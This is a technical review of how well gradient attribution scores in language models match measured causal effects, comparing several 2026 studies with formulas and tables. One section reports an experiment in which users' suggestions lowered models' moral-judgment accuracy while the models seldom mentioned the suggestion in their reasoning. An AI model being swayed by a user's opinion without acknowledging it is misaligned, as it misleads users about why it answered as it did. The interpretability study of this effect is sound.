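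Checking a method's mathematical properties can't replace a matched test. On the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, Integrated Gradients rankings beat random order for 91% of generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, despite large completeness errors. Error size correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22), so it poorly predicted which rankings would fail.

Completeness concerns the sum of the attributions, not their order, which affects the deletion and insertion results. Nguyen compared each ranking with five random orders, which are easy to beat, so these percentages don't measure how close the rankings came to the best possible order.

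## How closely do gradient scores match measured effects in language models?

Three studies from 2026 compared gradient scores with measured effects in text generators and found typical rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.68. Other studies only check whether removing the top-ranked tokens harms the prediction more than removing others.

### Swapping one word for another

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) measured replacement effects in three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were artificial lookup tasks of 129 to 298 tokens. A typical prompt contains records such as "river: M" surrounded by unrelated prose, and the model must give the letter that belongs to a given word.

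The researchers tested 12 tokens in each prompt, some from the records that lead to the answer, some from other records and some from the filler. The score was the answer's logit minus the logit of a letter that appears in none of the records. They replaced each token twice, each time with a different random token of the same kind, such as an unused letter for a letter, and averaged the sizes of the two changes in the score.

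The effects of the two replacements correlated at 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. Since the effect of one replacement only moderately predicts the effect of another, a gradient can't be expected to predict the effect of a single replacement perfectly.

Gradient times input did much worse than that. Its correlation with the averaged effects was 0.18 to 0.33 across the seven artificial datasets. RIFT, the attention-based score that Jin and colleagues propose, reached 0.52 to 0.63 on the same datasets. It reached 0.67 and 0.68 on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but they report no gradient results for those.

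RIFT treats the model as an electrical network. In each layer, information can stay at a token's position or move to a later one. If $A^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, then the step from $j$ to $i$ has conductance

$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{\ell}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\big),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the information stays put and 0 if it moves. The resistance of a step is $1/c_\ell$. A path takes one step per layer from token $s$ to the last position of the prompt, and the token's score depends only on its easiest path:

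$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{P} \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a model has 28 layers and a step that stays at the same position has length 1.6. If the last position gives a token an attention of 0.4 in one layer, the step to that token has length $2/0.4 = 5$, and the whole path has length $27 \times 1.6 + 5 = 48.2$. With an attention of 0.01, the step has length 200 and the path 243.2. The scores are about 0.021 and 0.004, so one strong connection is enough to rank a token near the top.

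But attention is not always a better guide than gradients. Attention rollout, an older method that adds up all the paths, correlated with the same effects at only about 0.03 to 0.32. In a 28-layer model, 28 paths lead to the last position from the token just before it, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Adding up paths therefore gives tokens high scores mostly for being early in the prompt.

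### A zero baseline and a real replacement

Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing a token's embedding with zeros, but Jin and colleagues replaced tokens with other tokens. The two replacements can produce different token rankings even if the score is perfectly linear, so the low correlation for gradient times input doesn't show that the gradient itself is as uninformative as the correlation suggests.

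In the earlier example, "dog" had the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.5, −0.2). Suppose "baby" appears elsewhere in the prompt, with the embedding (3, 0) and the gradient (0.1, 0.9). The table shows what happens if "cat", with the embedding (1, 3), replaces either word.

| Word | Gradient times input | Change when "cat" replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| baby | 0.3 | +2.5 |

Gradient times input ranks "dog" highest, but swapping "baby" has a much larger effect than swapping "dog". Jin and colleagues don't report results for the gradient times the difference between the new and old embeddings, which would estimate the effect of each swap.

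The treatment of signs could also have lowered the result. The measured effects are absolute values. If gradient times input kept its signs, a token with a large negative score would rank last even though replacing it has a large effect. The researchers don't state whether they removed the signs. Signs clearly matter in their data, because RIFT, which is never negative, correlated with the signed effects at only 0.29 to 0.47.

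### Removing edits to internal states

The highest correlations come from an experiment that did not edit words. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's suggestion affects a model's reasoning. They gave Gemma 4 E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model posts describing a moral conflict and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts included a statement that the user thought so.

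The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. In 500 responses from each model, the researchers found 4 clear mentions of the suggestion by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek, though their keyword search may have missed some.

To locate the suggestion's influence, they held a response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small network, the edit module, to reproduce the difference. The module adds a vector $z_j$ to the internal state at each position $j$ after a layer near the middle of the model. When the prompt lacks the suggestion, these edits should move the model's predictions towards those it would make with the suggestion. Another set of edits does the reverse.

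If $\ell(z)$ is the average KL divergence between the edited predictions and the target predictions, the benefit of the edits is

$$U(z) = \ell(0) - \ell(z).$$

The researchers used Integrated Gradients to divide this benefit among the positions, with 16 points on the path from no edits to the full edits. To measure causal effects, they set one edit to zero, left the others in place and reran the later layers. They did this for the five edits with the largest attributions in each sequence and five others chosen at random. The median rank correlation between attributions and measured effects across sequences was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek.

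Part of this agreement comes from the size of the edits. Ranking the ten edits by the length of $z_j$ alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so Integrated Gradients improved on this ranking more for Gemma than for DeepSeek.

Im and colleagues also tried a form of relevance propagation, which replaces some of the gradients with altered ones. Its correlations were only 0.18 and 0.16. The altered gradients may be the cause, but so may the point at which they were computed. The researchers computed them with no edits applied, while the ablation removes one edit from the full set. If either of two edits is enough to produce the effect, the gradient at the start gives both full credit, yet removing just one from the full set changes nothing. Integrated Gradients averages over the whole path, so it at least includes points near the full set.

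The experiment provides little evidence about prompt words, because by the middle of the network, the state at a comma or a line break can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents were among the top 5% of attributions in their sequence, though an indent has little meaning of its own. The edits are also an imperfect imitation, since in DeepSeek they removed only 47.8% of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the suggestion.

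A further test used the original models without the edit module. The researchers took the internal states at the question and at filler tokens from a run with one prompt and inserted them into a run with the other. This removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Depending on the model and the group of tokens, it removed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much divergence as inserting the states from the same number of random tokens. The attributions therefore identified positions that carry some of the suggestion's influence, but the test measured whole groups of tokens, so it doesn't show how accurate individual scores are.

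### Patching a token's contribution

Pramanik and colleagues compared plain token gradients with activation patching, another internal intervention, which inserts values from one run of a model into another. They replaced the information that reached the final position from a given token with values from a reference run, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The 2,000 examples came from stories, biographies and prompts with a distant clue.

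| Method | Correlation, GPT-J 6B | Correlation, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Ranking from causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA without its attention factor | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Patching HETA's top five tokens in GPT-J lowered the log-probability by 0.143 on average (a fall in probability of about 13%), compared with 0.067 (about 6%) for the top five by gradient. Of the top ten tokens by gradient, 35% had almost no effect when patched, compared with 12% of HETA's top ten.

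HETA, the researchers' own method, has an advantage because part of its score already measures the effect of masking each token. But the masking term doesn't account for all of its lead over gradient methods. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the text with a plausible wrong one and then deleted tokens in order of their scores. HETA averaged 0.63 across four models, compared with 0.49 for HETA without the masking term and 0.32 for Integrated Gradients.

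These figures warrant caution. The test patches the tokens that each method ranks highest, so the methods may be tested on different tokens. The reported standard deviation of HETA's correlation across examples is also only 0.03. With a mean of 0.78, that would be impossible if each correlation covered five tokens, because swapping two neighbouring ranks would change the correlation by at least 0.1.

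In another benchmark from the HETA paper, each prompt joins an irrelevant story to a science passage that contains the answer. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. These shares add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1, but the reported scores are 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and −0.41 to −0.28 for Integrated Gradients. Without an explanation of the scale, the size of that gap means little.

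HETA also scores highest on the soft perturbation tests, with a Soft-NC of 10.3 for GPT-J on the distant-clue prompts, against 1.87 for Integrated Gradients. For Llama 3.1 70B, the two values are 9.9 and 0.13. Some of the Soft-NS values in the same experiment are negative and others are above 2, so they must be on a different scale from the 0-to-1 version described earlier. These scores don't measure how closely any gradient score matches the effect of an individual token.

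### Removing the top-ranked tokens

*Jacobian Scopes* covers more models, but it tests groups of tokens. The researchers used six LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 story passages and 1,000 German texts with English translations. They set the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero, recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct final word, and summarised it as an area. They then repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zeros.

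The table shows the areas for two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, with signs reversed here so that higher values are better.

| Method | LLaMA 3.2 3B, stories, zeros | Same, padding | Gemma 3 4B, translation, zeros | Same, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Semantic Scope (gradient norm) | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
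| Gradient times input (length) | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Random order | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Every gradient method beat random order, here and in the other ten combinations. Gradient methods therefore find tokens whose removal matters, even though gradients measure the effect of tiny changes and this test makes large ones.

With zeros, the best Scope significantly beat the better of the two older methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 0.03 to 0.16. In the other two, both on translation, there was no clear winner for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Integrated Gradients won for Gemma 3 4B. The best method's lead over random order was much larger, between 0.6 and 1.5. The comparison slightly favors the Scopes because it picks the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, using the same results that it then tests.

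All three Scopes are gradient methods, so these results show which gradient to use but not how gradients compare with causal measurements. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well on a test about one particular word, given that neither uses information about which word that is. The researchers suggest that tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones that high-probability predictions depend on.

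In some models, the choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of Scope. With padding tokens instead of zeros, Integrated Gradients lost its lead for Gemma 3 4B on translation, and Temperature Scope went from last among the gradient methods to first. For Gemma 3 1B on stories, the best gradient method scored 1.67 with zeros, compared with 0.42 for random order, but only 0.81 with padding, compared with 0.63 for random order.

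Shilpika and colleagues tested their Probabilistic Attribution score against gradient times input and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. They used six of their small models and the same seven prompts as before. They looked at deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with a measure called infidelity. If $a_i$ is a token's attribution and $R$ is a random set of tokens to perturb, infidelity is the average of

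$$\Big(\sum_{i \in R} a_i - \big[S(x) - S(x_{\text{perturbed}})\big]\Big)^2.$$

Unlike a deletion curve, infidelity depends on the size of the scores and not only on their order.

The researchers conclude that Probabilistic Attribution did better than the other methods or came close in most cases, but seven prompts are too few to establish a general advantage over gradients. The deletion test also suits Probabilistic Attribution, because the test replaces tokens and the method's score averages over replacements.

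### Closer agreement on time series

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* found much closer agreement between gradient scores and causal influence in transformers trained on time series, but there are good reasons to expect weaker agreement on text.

A gradient describes realistic changes to a temperature reading, which can rise from 20 to 20.1 degrees and still be an ordinary input, but words cannot change by such small amounts.

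The problem remains when the input is numeric. *Jacobian Scopes* tests LLaMA 3.2 on continuing series of two-digit numbers, each of which is a single token. Going from 29 to 30 is a small numerical change, but it switches the model's input from one row of the embedding table to another.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Intervention | Tokens compared | Gradient method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
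| Jin and colleagues | Swap for a token of the same kind | 12 chosen tokens per prompt | Gradient times input | Correlation 0.18–0.33 |
| Im and colleagues | Remove a learned edit to an internal state | 10 positions, half with top scores | Integrated Gradients | Median correlation 0.58 and 0.68 |
| Im and colleagues | The same | 10 positions, half with top scores | Relevance propagation | Median correlation 0.18 and 0.16 |
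| Pramanik and colleagues | Patch a token's contribution | Top-ranked tokens | Token gradients | Correlation 0.41 and 0.40 |
| *Jacobian Scopes* | Zero or padding embeddings | Top 5–20% together | Five variants | All better than random order |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Replace tokens | Groups, on seven prompts | Gradient times input, gradient-based Shapley values | Probabilistic Attribution better or close in most cases |

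The type of intervention probably explains much of the spread. Integrated Gradients did best where its baseline, no edits, matched what the ablation did to each position, and gradient times input did worst where its zero baseline did not match the swaps. But a matching baseline isn't enough, because Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did poorly for LLaMA 3.2 3B when the researchers set embeddings to zero.

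Two of the studies also tested attention rollout, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. Rollout's correlation was 0.47 to 0.49 with the patching effects and about 0.03 to 0.32 with the swaps in lookup tasks. The gradient correlations in the same two studies, about 0.40 and 0.18 to 0.33, differ by no more than that, so the difference could easily come from the models, prompts and interventions instead of the gradient formulas.

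The **choice of tokens** can raise a correlation a lot. Suppose five of ten edits have large effects and five have almost none, and a method separates the two groups perfectly but orders the edits within each group at random. The squared rank differences then add up to 20 per group on average, so the expected correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.76.$$

This is higher than either median that Im and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients. Their ten edits included five with top scores, so a respectable correlation may mostly show that the method separates strong edits from weak ones. When they included every position in ten sample responses from each model, the correlation was lower. They suspect noise dominates in that case because most positions have low attributions.

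In the lookup tasks, too, a score that only marks which tokens belong to the relevant records, and gives them all the same value, would correlate with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70, which is better than RIFT. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT may be good enough for finding the main evidence for an answer, but its ranking of the remaining tokens is not very reliable.

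How well the scores match also depends on the **gradient variant**, and no variant is best in every case. In the deletion tests, Integrated Gradients did much worse than the gradient norm for LLaMA 3.2 3B on stories but better for Gemma 3 4B on translation. "Gradient times input" was also computed as a vector length in those tests, so its results there don't carry over to the usual dot product.

**Noise in the measured effects** limits every correlation, but it explains only a small part of the poor result for gradient times input. Suppose each of two swaps measures a token's typical effect plus independent noise, and the two measurements correlate at $r$. With a total variance of 1, the typical effect has variance $r$ and the noise has variance $1 - r$. Averaging the two swaps halves the noise, so a perfect predictor of the typical effect would correlate with the average at

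$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r\,\big(r + \tfrac{1 - r}{2}\big)}} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1 + r}}.$$

For agreement of 0.59 to 0.71, this gives a ceiling of 0.86 to 0.91. Jin and colleagues treat this ceiling as a rule of thumb because they averaged absolute changes and used rank correlations. Dividing the gradient's correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 by the ceiling raises them only to about 0.2 to 0.4. Noise is a bigger problem for tokens outside the relevant records, where two swaps of the same token agreed at 0.29 to 0.43.
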